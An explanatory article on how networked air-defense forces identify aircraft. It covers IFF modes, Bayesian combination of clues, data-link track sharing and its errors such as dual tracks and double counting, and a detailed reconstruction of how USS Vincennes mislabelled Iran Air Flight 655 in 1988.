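# Shared track misidentification and fratricide in networked air and missile defense

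## How does an air-defense crew decide what an aircraft is?

Air and missile defense crews find aircraft and missiles in flight, decide which are enemies, and shoot those down before they reach their targets. Radar echoes give an object's position and, after a few sweeps, its speed and course, but not its nationality, and a crew on a ship or in a missile battery usually cannot see the aircraft. The crew therefore has to infer what the object is and whose it is, a process militaries call combat identification. A crew that gets this wrong can kill people on its own side (fratricide, or friendly fire) or aboard a civil aircraft, or it can let an enemy through. Modern forces also share their conclusions over radio networks called data links, so a crew may fire because of an identification made by another unit.

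The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a US doctrine manual, defines combat identification as knowing enough about a detected object to support a decision on whether to fire. (A 2023 edition changed one verb in the definition, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.) The commander decides how much is enough by weighing confidence in the identification against the consequences of a mistake. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that in a mass attack a commander may have to risk more friendly fire so that fewer missiles get through.

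Two incidents in the Persian Gulf in the late 1980s showed that a crew can die if it waits for better evidence and can kill civilians if it fires early. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. The United States then revised its rules to make clear that captains need not wait to be fired on. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with some 290 people aboard. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the contact was closing at five to six miles a minute, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles, the threat that had brought such a cruiser to the Gulf, would have left only seconds.

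### From echo to permission to fire

A single echo is only a detection. A computer or an operator opens a track after judging that several detections belong to one object. The track is the computer's running record of that object's position, speed, altitude and identity label, and operators refer to the object by its track number. All later evidence attaches to the track, so an operator who enters a clue on the wrong track attributes it to the wrong aircraft.

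Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's combined system of radar, computers and missiles, and its crew monitored aircraft from consoles in the combat information center. When the radar detected an object, the computer assigned it a track number. The identification supervisor interrogated the aircraft by radio, read any reply on a separate indicator and announced an identity. The tactical information coordinator followed the track on a console and called out its range and altitude over an internal voice circuit. Other crew members broadcast warnings on the military and international distress frequencies. An anti-air warfare coordinator was supposed to combine these reports, and a more senior officer, sitting beside the captain, advised on whether to fire. The captain made the decision and turned the firing key. Aegis did not determine what kind of aircraft it was tracking. The chairman of the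 Joint Chiefs wrote in 1988 that nobody had ever advertised it as able to do so, and that the decision still required human judgment.

In Patriot, the US Army's long-range surface-to-air missile system, fewer people carry out the same steps. A battery has a radar, launchers and an engagement control station, a cabin where a small crew watches the tracks. According to *FM-44-15-1*, an Army field manual, a battalion normally has six batteries, and its command post coordinates them. Software does much of the labelling. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that in the 2003 Iraq war Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system. The board thought this design was right for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the war the crews fought.

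Labelling a track and shooting at it require different permissions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three:

- Identification authority is the power to assign the label.
- Commit authority is the power to make a unit get ready, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or having a battery follow the track.
- Engagement authority is the power to fire.

One commander may hold all three, but the decision to fire is separate. A sector commander or higher normally holds the authority to engage enemy aircraft, and under centralized control a battery must ask permission for each track. Under decentralized control, higher headquarters monitors the battery and intervenes only by exception. A battery that has lost all communications operates autonomously, and its commander decides alone under the last rules received. Ballistic missiles leave no time to ask, so commanders delegate the authority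 to the battery. A track's label can therefore change who decides whether to fire. If the computer labels a track "ballistic missile", the battery may need no outside approval, whereas a higher commander would have made the decision if the same object had been labelled "aircraft".

### What each clue proves

The fastest clue is IFF (identification friend or foe). An interrogator on the ship or at the battery transmits a coded radio signal on 1,030 MHz, and a transponder aboard the aircraft replies on 1,090 MHz. Interrogations come in several modes. The US Navy training chapter *Identification Equipment* describes every mode in the table except Mode 5, which is newer.

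| Mode | Users | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | One of 32 codes, for a general identification or mission |
| 2 | Military | One of 4,096 codes, for a particular aircraft or ship |
| 3/A | Military and civil | One of 4,096 codes, mainly for air traffic control |
| C | Military and civil | Altitude, in steps of 100 feet |
| 4 | Military | An encrypted confirmation that the aircraft is friendly |
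| 5 | Military | An encrypted reply with stronger security than Mode 4 |

A valid reply in Mode 4 or 5 is strong evidence of a friend, since an enemy would need the current cryptographic key. The older modes are weaker evidence because a hostile pilot can set a civil code. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs noted that an attacker in the Gulf might send a Mode 3 code as camouflage, or send nothing at all. Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened US ships on 18 April 1988 had sent no reply in any mode all day. Replies in Modes 1, 2, 3/A and C also look alike, and the equipment distinguishes them only by keeping track of which question it has just sent. A genuine reply may also come from an aircraft other than the one the operator has in mind.

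Silence is much weaker evidence than a reply. A silent aircraft may be an enemy, but it may also be a friend with a broken transponder, the wrong key or a fuselage that is blocking the antenna. If the interrogation was in Mode 4 or 5, it may be any airliner. The Navy chapter has operators class an aircraft that does not answer as either "unknown" or "hostile", and the choice matters a great deal. Mode 4 worked badly in Iraq in 2003, so friendly aircraft often failed to reply. Mode 5, its successor, is better protected against this. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's test office, describes a "lethal interrogation" that a shooter sends just before firing and that draws a reply even from a transponder in standby. The trade publisher UST Media dates Mode 5's adoption as the military standard to July 2020. Mode 5 should make silent friends rarer, but it does not help crews tell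 an airliner from an enemy, because neither has it.

Other evidence does not depend on the aircraft's cooperation. Electronic support receivers detect the target's own radar, which can indicate its type, but an aircraft that emits nothing stays ambiguous, and a pilot can leave the radar off. Radar can also compare features of the echo, such as the flicker from turning engine blades, with a library of known types, though this works better from some angles than from others. Even a correct type does not always show which side an aircraft is on. The Iranian F-14s that worried the US Navy in 1988 were American-built, and the Navy flew F-14s too.

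Crews also consider how the aircraft flies, but its speed and height often fit many types of aircraft. US forces had observed Iranian F-14s patrolling at 350 to 400 knots, and Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, was climbing at about 380. Failure to answer a radio warning counts against an aircraft only if its crew heard the warning and knew it was meant for them. Following a ship's directions can also be dangerous. In June 1988 a British Airways flight near Dubai turned as USS Halyburton directed and immediately had a near miss with another civil aircraft.

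Air corridors and timetables support what doctrine calls procedural identification, in which an aircraft that keeps to the rules is presumed friendly and one that breaks them may be hostile. Both inferences are weak. Eighteen commercial routes crossed the Persian Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable water, so a fighter could hardly avoid flying in one, and an attacker might choose to. Airliners can also miss their scheduled times. Flight 655 left 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, and the US command in the Gulf had first sent its ships airline timetables only five days earlier. In formation assessment, another procedural method, an operator copies the label of one aircraft onto others flying with it. The Joint Chiefs call this "guilt by association" and warn that it raises the risk of hitting friends and of protecting enemies.

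Doctrine counts visual recognition among the positive methods of identification, those that rest on physical evidence, but it often comes too late. Visibility around Vincennes was an estimated 8 to 10 miles, and Iran's Maverick missiles could hit a ship from 13 nautical miles. People also see what they expect to see. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot both down, killing 26 people.

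### What a label permits

According to Pietkiewicz, NATO's standardization agreement (STANAG) 1241 has four basic identity labels: friend, hostile, neutral and unknown. Two more, assumed friend and suspect, cover cases where the evidence favors one identity but is not conclusive.

None of these labels is an order to fire. Rules of engagement, the directives that set out when a force may use its weapons, determine how a crew may act on each label, and the joint force commander approves what "hostile" means for each operation. A weapons control status then sets how freely units may shoot. Under "weapons free" they may fire at any track they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they need a hostile identification first. Under "weapons hold" they fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. An unknown or suspect track is therefore a possible target under the first status and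 normally protected under the other two. A track labeled friend or assumed friend is off limits, even if it is actually an enemy, and neutral tracks are off limits unless they attack. Whatever the label or status, a unit commander keeps the right to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so a captain who reads an unknown aircraft's approach as an attack can fire even if no one has established what it is.

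### Adding the clues together

Operators often weigh the evidence by hand, as *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) notes. NATO also has a formal method, the identification data combining process of STANAG 4162, which uses Bayes' rule. Bodenmüller (2018), in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, sets out the mathematics. For each clue *D*, the system holds a table of how probable that clue would be if the object belonged to each possible class *B* (own forces, enemy forces, civil traffic and so on). It multiplies these likelihoods together, multiplies the result by the share of each class that planners expect in the area, which the standard calls the force mix ratio, and rescales so that the answers add up to one:

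$$p(B_j \mid D_1,\dots,D_n) = \frac{p(B_j)\prod_i p(D_i \mid B_j)}{\sum_k p(B_k)\prod_i p(D_i \mid B_k)}$$

Suppose a ship is tracking an aircraft that does not answer encrypted IFF, is outside every air corridor and is flying fast toward the ship.

| | Friendly military | Airliner | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of traffic | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of no encrypted reply | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
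| Chance of being outside corridors | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a fast, direct approach | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Product of the four | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0250 |
| Resulting probability | 5.4% | 5.4% | 89.3% |

No single clue came close to proving that the aircraft was an enemy, but together they put the probability at 89%. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the clues are conditionally independent, meaning that among objects of the same class, one clue makes another neither more nor less likely. Real clues are often not independent in this way. Battle damage that disables a friendly aircraft's transponder may also make the pilot fly home by the shortest route, outside the corridors and straight over the ship. Suppose a friend with a dead transponder is always outside the corridors and makes a direct approach 40% of the time. The friend's product becomes 0.012, and with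 the same sensor reports, the chance that the crew is about to shoot at its own side rises from 5% to 31%.

The expected mix of traffic matters even more. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy missiles in the 2003 war, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If the example has 4,000 friends to one enemy and no airliners, the same three clues yield a 2.4% chance that the aircraft is an enemy. Stroscher and Schneider (2000), who helped to develop the standard, reported in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* that imprecise prior figures caused no problem in their feasibility study, provided that the sensors were known and contributed something. That may well be true for small errors, but it cannot be true for a force mix that planners drew up for a different kind of war.

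The system turns these probabilities into a label using a loss table, which sets a penalty for giving each label to each class of object. It recommends the label with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a false "hostile" has a penalty of 100 and a correct one has none, while "suspect" has a penalty of 10 if the aircraft is harmless and 5 if it is an enemy. With the 89% result, the expected penalty is 10.7 for "hostile" and 5.5 for "suspect", so the system recommends "suspect". Bodenmüller describes switching to a different loss table at moments such as when the aircraft enters the ship's self-defense zone. If the new table raises the penalty for calling an enemy "suspect" to 50, then even with no new information about what the aircraft is, the expected penalty for "suspect" rises to 45.7 and the recommendation changes to "hostile".

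An aircraft's label combines evidence with assumptions about air traffic and a judgment about which mistake would be worse. The system can show its own operator where sources conflict. Bodenmüller points out that when it sends only the finished label over a data link, the receiving units cannot tell what the label was based on.

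## How does one unit's label reach the others, and what goes wrong on the way?

Air-defense units used to pass tracks to one another by voice. This became too slow as aircraft got faster, and by the late 1950s the US military had begun to connect its computers by radio. The two data links that matter most for friendly fire are Link 11 and its successor, Link 16. The Federation of American Scientists' *Electronics Material Officer*, a US Navy course text, describes such links as working "without the delays imposed by human intervention". This means that a wrong label reaches other units as fast as a correct one, and no one has to approve it first.

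Link 11 and Link 16 distribute information that a unit has already processed from its radar, IFF and other sensors, as Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) explains. A ship sends a track with its identity label but not the radar echoes, although some later systems do pool raw measurements and compute a composite track from them. Limited capacity was probably one reason for this design. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a handbook for all four US services, gives a throughput of 1.8 kilobits per second for Link 11 and about 54 for Link 16.

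### From one radar to every screen

On Link 11, one unit acts as the net control station and calls on the others in turn to send their tracks. If the control station stops working, so does the link. Link 16 doesn't need a control station because it divides every second into 128 time slots and assigns them to units in advance.

Suppose a destroyer detects an aircraft that nobody else has reported. Its computer opens a track and gives it a network track number from a block that planners assigned to the ship before the operation. Link 11 numbers have four digits, each from 0 to 7. Link 16 numbers have five characters, which allows more than half a million of them, but a force that uses both links can use only the 3,968 numbers that work on both. One Patriot battalion's coordination center needs a block of 512, about an eighth of that total, so numbers can become scarce.

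The destroyer then broadcasts the track. Every receiving unit stores it in what McDonald, describing a Johns Hopkins University simulation of Link 16, calls a remote track file. A cruiser that has its own radar track of the aircraft must work out whether the two tracks belong to the same object. Its computer compares them and, if they agree closely enough, correlates them, which means it treats them as one track under one network number from then on.

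If both ships kept reporting the aircraft, they would waste capacity and clutter the picture. The links therefore give one unit reporting responsibility for each track. A 2014 manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff leaves the choice to algorithms that rely on track quality, a number from 0 to 7 on Link 11 and from 0 to 15 on Link 16. On Link 11 it depends on the sensor's accuracy, the time since the last detection, the object's speed and how well the reporting unit knows its own position. If the destroyer is reporting the aircraft at quality 8 and the cruiser's track quality reaches 12, the cruiser takes over reporting and the destroyer stops. The message standard, MIL-STD-6016, sets how big the lead must be, but the Pentagon does not publish it openly.

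On Link 16, each track quality value stands for the same range of position error for every unit. The top value requires an accuracy better than 50 feet, and a 0 marks a track from a unit that has no sensor of its own feeding the system. On Link 11, each type of platform defines the top value for itself, so a track rated 7 by one ship may be less accurate than a track rated 7 by another.

Reporting responsibility depends on how accurately a unit knows the aircraft's position. The ship with the most accurate radar position reports both the track and its label, even if another unit knows much more about what the aircraft is. For example, a cruiser may hold reporting responsibility while a pilot 50 miles away has seen the markings on the aircraft's tail.

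The pilot's knowledge can still get into the shared picture if someone enters it. A unit can use a Link 16 track management message to announce a change of identity or dispute the identity another unit is reporting. Units can also request an update on a track or report that their IFF readings differ from those on the link. The Air Land Sea Application Center's handbook lists these messages and leaves the detailed procedures to a separate joint manual. The handbook assigns track disputes to the joint interface control officer, who runs the force's data links and their associated voice circuits with a small staff. Two units that disagree may therefore need a third party to settle it, which can take longer than a captain has to decide.

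### What travels with the label

The handbook gives an example of a complete Link 16 identification: air, friend, fighter, combat air patrol, F/A-18, Canada. A receiver learns in some detail what the sender believes, but not why. *Ersatz MIL-STD-6016* (2026), an unofficial reconstruction of the standard from public documents, lists track number, position, speed, course, identity, type, nationality and track quality for an air track. Neither list includes how sure the sender is of the identity. Link 16 can carry some evidence separately, such as IFF codes, but the receiver has to match it to the right track and judge what it proves.

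Every unit on Link 16 regularly broadcasts its own encrypted position and identity, which is a much better basis for labeling it a friend than inference. The Air Land Sea Application Center considers this one of the link's most important benefits and expects it to reduce fratricide. The broadcasts identify only units on the network with working equipment and the right keys.

Information also gets lost between links. Forces often use Link 11 and Link 16 together, with one ship forwarding tracks from each to the other. In 2000 some US warships still ran older combat software that could handle only Link 11's message formats. Their equipment translated incoming Link 16 messages and dropped the extra detail and precision, and the operator could not tell which link a message had come from. Forwarding also made Navy F-14D fighters that had no air controller appear on Link 11 as if the forwarding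 ship were controlling them.

### How tracks go wrong

*Navy Interoperability*, by CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, describes a destroyer, an AWACS radar plane and an F-18 fighter that exchange data on one jet but each show the jet's position, course or identity differently. Lee, in a history of fleet air defense, records severe problems between ships on Link 11 and, in the same period, many friend-on-friend engagements in exercises. The timing doesn't establish that the link caused the engagements, but it could have done so in several ways.

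The most basic problem is misalignment. A ship reports where an aircraft is by adding a radar bearing and range to its own position, and an error in any of these puts the track in the wrong place. If a radar points one degree off, an aircraft 60 nautical miles away appears about one nautical mile from its true position. Navies correct for this with a procedure called gridlock, in which two ships compare the positions they report for aircraft both can see, and one shifts its data until they match.

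Miller and David, in *Battle Group Gridlock Demonstration* (1981), explained why that was not enough. Crews recalculated the corrections only every 30 to 45 minutes, or when they noticed a large error, and the alignment could drift in between. Operators could read the corrections on a display but could not judge whether they were right. Miller and David also recorded half an hour of air traffic with two radars about 35 nautical miles apart near Washington. They knew exactly where both radars stood, but the tracks still didn't line up, because the bearing errors changed with the direction the radar was pointing. The Navy's procedure could correct a constant shift and sometimes a constant rotation, but not errors that varied with direction. A new algorithm that allowed for these errors aligned the two sets of tracks to nearly the limit set by radar noise. Miller later reported an automatic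 version that aligned tracks continuously aboard the carrier Kennedy. Satellite navigation has since made it much easier to determine a ship's position, but the Washington experiment suggests that this alone will not fix a radar's bearing errors.

Misalignment leads to dual tracks, where the network holds two tracks for one aircraft. Suppose a friendly fighter broadcasts its position, and a ship's misaligned radar places it a mile and a half away. The ship's computer fails to match the two positions and reports a second track as unknown. The screen shows a friend with an unidentified aircraft beside it, and a crew that fires at the unidentified one will hit the friend. Two ships may also fire at what they take to be two targets. Dual tracks are common enough that the number of tracks per real aircraft became a standard measure of an air picture's quality. Link 16 has a correlation message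 that removes them by naming the track number to keep and the one to drop. But according to the Air Land Sea Application Center, Patriot in 2000 tracked every radar return in its area and gave operators no way to correlate tracks by hand, so it could flood the network with tracks without its crew knowing.

Miscorrelation is the opposite mistake, in which a computer merges the tracks of two different aircraft. Suppose an enemy aircraft follows a friendly one at a distance of a mile and the computer merges their tracks. If the merged track is labelled "friend", the enemy is protected, and if it is labelled "hostile", the friend is in danger. Changing how close two tracks must be before the computer merges them cannot reduce both miscorrelation and dual tracks. With a limit of half a mile, a one-mile misalignment produces dual tracks. A two-mile limit prevents this but merges the tracks of aircraft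 flying a mile apart. Only better alignment or other information about the aircraft helps with both errors.

Two tracks can also swap labels without either being dropped. Suppose two aircraft approach each other, one labeled friend and one hostile. Their echoes merge for a few sweeps of the radar, and when they separate, the computer attaches each echo to the wrong track. Both tracks still have good track quality, but both labels are wrong. Civil air traffic control has the same problem. Gertz (1977), in a tracking system designed at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, dealt separately with swapped transponder codes and with cases in which the possible matches between echoes and tracks are intertwined. If someone thinks to send a new IFF interrogation after the aircraft cross, a reply from at least one of them can reveal the swap.

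Reused track numbers mislead people more than computers. When two units correlate their tracks of the same aircraft, the system drops one of the track numbers and can later assign it to another aircraft. An officer who then asks over the voice circuit for the altitude of the old number gets the other aircraft's altitude. Iran Air Flight 655's track number changed in this way, from 4474 to 4131, within minutes of takeoff.

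The last error occurs when a label stays on a track after the evidence for it no longer applies. A jet answers an IFF interrogation, and the computer labels its track "friend". The jet flies behind a mountain, and the computer keeps the track going by prediction, which engineers call coasting. A different aircraft comes out near the predicted position, and the computer attaches the new echoes to the old track, which still has the friend label. Track quality depends partly on the time since the last detection, so it drops while the radar detects nothing, but it recovers with the first good echoes. The label doesn't reflect the age of its evidence, so "friend" looks the same whether the IFF reply came ten seconds or ten minutes ago.

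### One report counted twice

In each of these errors, a track or label ends up on the wrong object. A network can also make people too sure of a label even when every track is in the right place. This happens when a receiver mistakes a repeated report for new evidence, which is called double counting.

In terms of odds, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a track is hostile (*H*) by how much more likely the report *r* is if the track is hostile than if it is not:

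$$\frac{P(H \mid r)}{P(\text{not } H \mid r)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the odds that an aircraft is hostile start at 1 to 20, and a destroyer sends a report that is five times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a harmless one. The odds rise to 5 to 20, a probability of 20%. If the same report arrives again by another route and the receiver multiplies by five again, the odds become 25 to 20, or about 56%. A third copy raises them to 125 to 20, or about 86%.

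The correct factor for the second report is how much more likely it is if *H* is true than if *H* is false, *given that the first report has already arrived*. A copy of the first report will arrive whether or not the aircraft is hostile, so its factor is one and the probability should stay at 20%. If the second report came from a different sensor whose errors were independent of the first sensor's, the factor would be five and the probability would rise to 56%. The receiver therefore needs to know where a report came from to decide how much weight to give it.

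The difference can change a decision. In the previous section's loss table for a ship's self-defense zone, a false "hostile" has a penalty of 100, while "suspect" has a penalty of 50 for an enemy and 10 for a harmless aircraft. The recommended label is "suspect" at both 20% and 56%. At 86%, which results from two extra copies of one report, the expected penalty is about 14 for "hostile" and 45 for "suspect", so the recommendation changes to "hostile".

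Giving one unit reporting responsibility prevents much of this for positions, since each new report replaces the last one, but it protects labels less well. Suppose the destroyer labels a track "suspect" and the cruiser accepts the label without checking it. Ten minutes later the cruiser has the better radar fix and takes over the reporting, with the label unchanged. A watch officer on a third ship has now seen two ships call the aircraft suspect, and may also have heard it on the voice circuit, though only one crew examined any evidence. The officer would be even less likely to notice this on a ship that could not tell which link a message came from.

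### A remedy for positions

Robotics engineers face the same problem when machines share estimates of where things are. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says it can arise when one of two data streams already contains measurements from the other. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which describes drones that track objects at sea, says it can also arise when information is relayed from one machine to the next.

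Each estimate consists of a position *x* and a covariance matrix *P*, which describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction. The usual way to combine two independent estimates is to add the inverses of their covariances. If each has a typical error of 100 meters, the combined estimate has a typical error of 71 meters. But if the second estimate is a copy of the first, the real error is still 100 meters, even though the calculation gives 71. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) notes that adding information this way can make the result overconfident when the relationship between the two errors is unknown.

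The most widely used remedy is covariance intersection, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) credits to Julier and Uhlmann. It takes a weighted average in place of the sum, with a weight *ω* between 0 and 1:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega) P_B^{-1}$$

$$x = P\left[\omega P_A^{-1} x_A + (1-\omega) P_B^{-1} x_B\right]$$

The system picks the weight that minimizes some measure of the resulting uncertainty. If two estimates each have an error of 100 meters, the combined error is 100 meters whatever the weight, so a copy adds no confidence. Combining estimates can still help when they are accurate in different directions. Suppose one radar is accurate to 10 meters east–west and 100 meters north–south, and the other is the reverse. With equal weights, the combined estimate has an error of about 14 meters in both directions.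 Treating the radars as independent would give 10 meters. The larger figure allows for the possibility that they are not independent.

The method guarantees that the stated uncertainty will not be smaller than the true one, however the two errors are related. It states the same uncertainty even when the errors are independent, which is why *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's results pessimistic. Engineers would like less pessimistic results when they know something about how the errors are related, but *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with such partial knowledge as a field of active research, whereas fusion without it is mature.

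The guarantee also assumes that each unit reports its uncertainty accurately and that both estimates concern the same object. If a ship's radar is off by a degree and its reported uncertainty doesn't account for that, covariance intersection will pass the error on. If the ship's computer has wrongly matched tracks from two different aircraft, the method will combine them into a single estimated position where there may be no aircraft.

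### Why labels are harder

Identity labels have no covariance matrix and can't be averaged as position estimates often can, because there is nothing halfway between a friend and an enemy. Probabilities can be combined, though, by taking a weighted geometric mean of the odds. If two units each put the odds of "hostile" at 1 to 4, the result is also 1 to 4, so it doesn't matter if one unit merely copied the other. But if both units started from odds of 1 to 20 and gathered their evidence independently, the correct probability is 56%, and this method still gives 20%. Such caution loses a few meters of precision in a position estimate, but when a missile is attacking a ship, it could mean not firing in time.

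Even this requires the units to exchange probabilities. With only a finished label, the receiver cannot take out the evidence it has already counted.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that, where possible, machines send each other new information instead of their full estimates. For identity, this would mean sending the clue itself, such as the fact that the destroyer got no reply to an encrypted interrogation at 10:02. A receiver that later got the same clue through the cruiser could recognize it and count it once. Link 16's messages for IFF codes partly do this, but a visual sighting or an officer's reading of a flight path is harder to fit into a code field.

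## How did an airliner come to be labelled an F-14 aboard USS Vincennes in 1988?

The F-14 label on Iran Air Flight 655 came from one IFF reading that an operator aboard USS Vincennes attached to the wrong aircraft. Other crew members heard the label over the ship's voice circuits, saw it on a large display and passed it on. Very little of this happened over a data link, and the ship's computer held the airliner's correct height and transponder code throughout. More than three minutes after the F-14 report, several crew members also wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Investigators can explain the label fairly well, but they still disagree about the reports of a descent.

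Most of the evidence comes from the inquiry that Rear Admiral William Fogarty led for the U.S. Department of Defense. His team had computer tapes of the data on each track and of most operators' button presses, but not those of the captain and his two main advisers. The tapes did not capture speech, and *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, notes that nobody recorded the internal voice circuits on which the crew discussed the aircraft. Fogarty had to rely on people's memories of what was said, in hearings that opened ten days after the event.

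### Seven minutes

Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military and civil aircraft shared, at 10:17 Iranian time on 3 July. By then, Vincennes had been firing at Iranian small boats for about four minutes. Its radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and the first missile struck seven minutes and eight seconds later.

| Time | Data in the ship's computer | What the crew did or reported |
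|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The identification supervisor consults the airline timetable |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The supervisor reports "Mode II-1100" and a possible F-14; an operator tags the track "F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
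| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The ship launches two missiles |
| 10:24 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hits |

All 290 people aboard the airliner died. The only identity code the Aegis computer received from the plane was 6760 in Mode III, the mode civil aircraft use. The control tower had assigned that code.

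### A reply from the airfield

The Aegis system interrogated aircraft and attached each reply to a track. The identification supervisor also read replies on a separate indicator. These did not always enter the computer, so the supervisor had to work out which aircraft had sent them.

To pick out one aircraft in busy airspace, the indicator displayed only the replies from a chosen area, known as a gate. Equipment can sort replies by distance because a more distant aircraft's reply takes longer to arrive. The supervisor "hooked" the airliner (selected its symbol on the screen) as it left Bandar Abbas, which put the gate over the airfield. The symbol then moved with the airliner, but the gate stayed where it was until someone reset it by hand, and the supervisor left it there for almost 90 seconds. In its first two minutes on radar the airliner came seven nautical miles closer to the ship, so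 a reply from an aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could appear on the indicator while the airliner was selected.

The supervisor recalled reading a Mode II reply with the code 1100. Only military aircraft use Mode II, and US forces had seen an Iranian F-14 use that code. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment. Fogarty concluded that a fighter or transport parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. An aircraft on the ground there would normally have been below the ship's horizon, but that morning a layer of air over the sea was bending radio waves along the surface, an effect called ducting. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, found Fogarty's explanation plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source.

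Fogarty also mentioned possible confusion with a military aircraft that was sending code 11 in Mode I. That aircraft appeared on the ship's radar only around the time of the launch, about four minutes after the supervisor's report, so it cannot explain the original reading. It may, however, have affected what people remembered.

Someone aboard may have suggested that the aircraft was a fighter before the Mode II reply appeared to confirm it. Three crew members recalled hearing of an F-4 or F-14 during the first minute, and Crist wrote that the initial identification was "in question".

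The crew had two chances to catch the mistake. The first came when the tactical information coordinator, after hearing the report, interrogated the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. Iranian military aircraft also used that mode, so the reply did not rule out an F-14, but the main evidence for one did not reappear. The second was the airline timetable, which listed Flight 655, but the airliner had left late. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, adds that the dark room and a difference in time zones contributed to the crew missing the flight.

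### From one operator to the whole room

The supervisor announced the possible F-14 "to all stations" on an internal voice circuit. The ship reserved this circuit for Captain Rogers and a few senior coordinators, but other operators had switched themselves in, and so many people were talking that it was hard to get a message across. Within the same minute, an operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched. The air defense adviser beside Rogers then radioed the task force commander that an F-14 was inbound.

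The large screens displayed the wrong label prominently but could not show altitude, the best evidence against it. An operator could attach a tag of up to 24 characters to any track. To see the aircraft's altitude, a person had to select its track and read a small text display on a console. The airliner was selected on seven consoles in the first minute, but Rogers had his set to the small boats, which he thought were the more immediate danger.

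The ship's radio warnings changed as the crew adopted the F-14 label. On the military distress frequency, they addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" at 10:19, an "Iranian fighter" at 10:21 and an "Iranian F-14" at 10:22. On the civil distress frequency, they were still calling an "unknown aircraft" at 10:22. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, the airliner's crew could monitor only the civil frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it because he was busy with takeoff and air traffic control. Rogers took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostile intent.

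Link 11 played only a small part in spreading the label. Vincennes sent the airliner's track out on the link, but the frigate USS Sides, whose captain judged the aircraft harmless, learned of the "F-14" from a report by Vincennes. The task force commander had no usable data link.

The crew's memories of the civil code suggest how much information they took from one another. The airliner's code was 6760, but the supervisor recalled 6675. An air controller also recalled 6675 and claimed to have read it on a console, although the computer held 6760. With thousands of codes possible, two people are very unlikely to have misremembered the same wrong one independently. Fogarty attributed the error to imperfect recall. The parked aircraft may also have been answering in both modes. In that case, the supervisor read its code correctly, and the controller later got it from the supervisor.

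### The descent that did not happen

Rogers did not fire on the F-14 label alone. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, his air-defense adviser asked to engage it, but Rogers waited because the ship had not detected radar emissions that would have suggested a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his review that Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, which Crowe timed at 10:23:45. Shortly after that, the tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later.

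The coordinator's console would have shown a steady climb. Crist found that the coordinator, fearing that the gun battle was distracting the officers, had been speaking up at every opening and was yelling by the end. The air-defense adviser could have read the true altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report to Rogers without looking. He later told the inquiry that he had "no reason to doubt" his operators.

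Three other watchstanders supported the coordinator's report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe wrote that it was "not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently". Four independent console readings would have been strong evidence of a descent. If the other three were only repeating what they had heard from the coordinator, Rogers had a single reading, and treating their reports as confirmation would have been double counting by voice instead of by data link.

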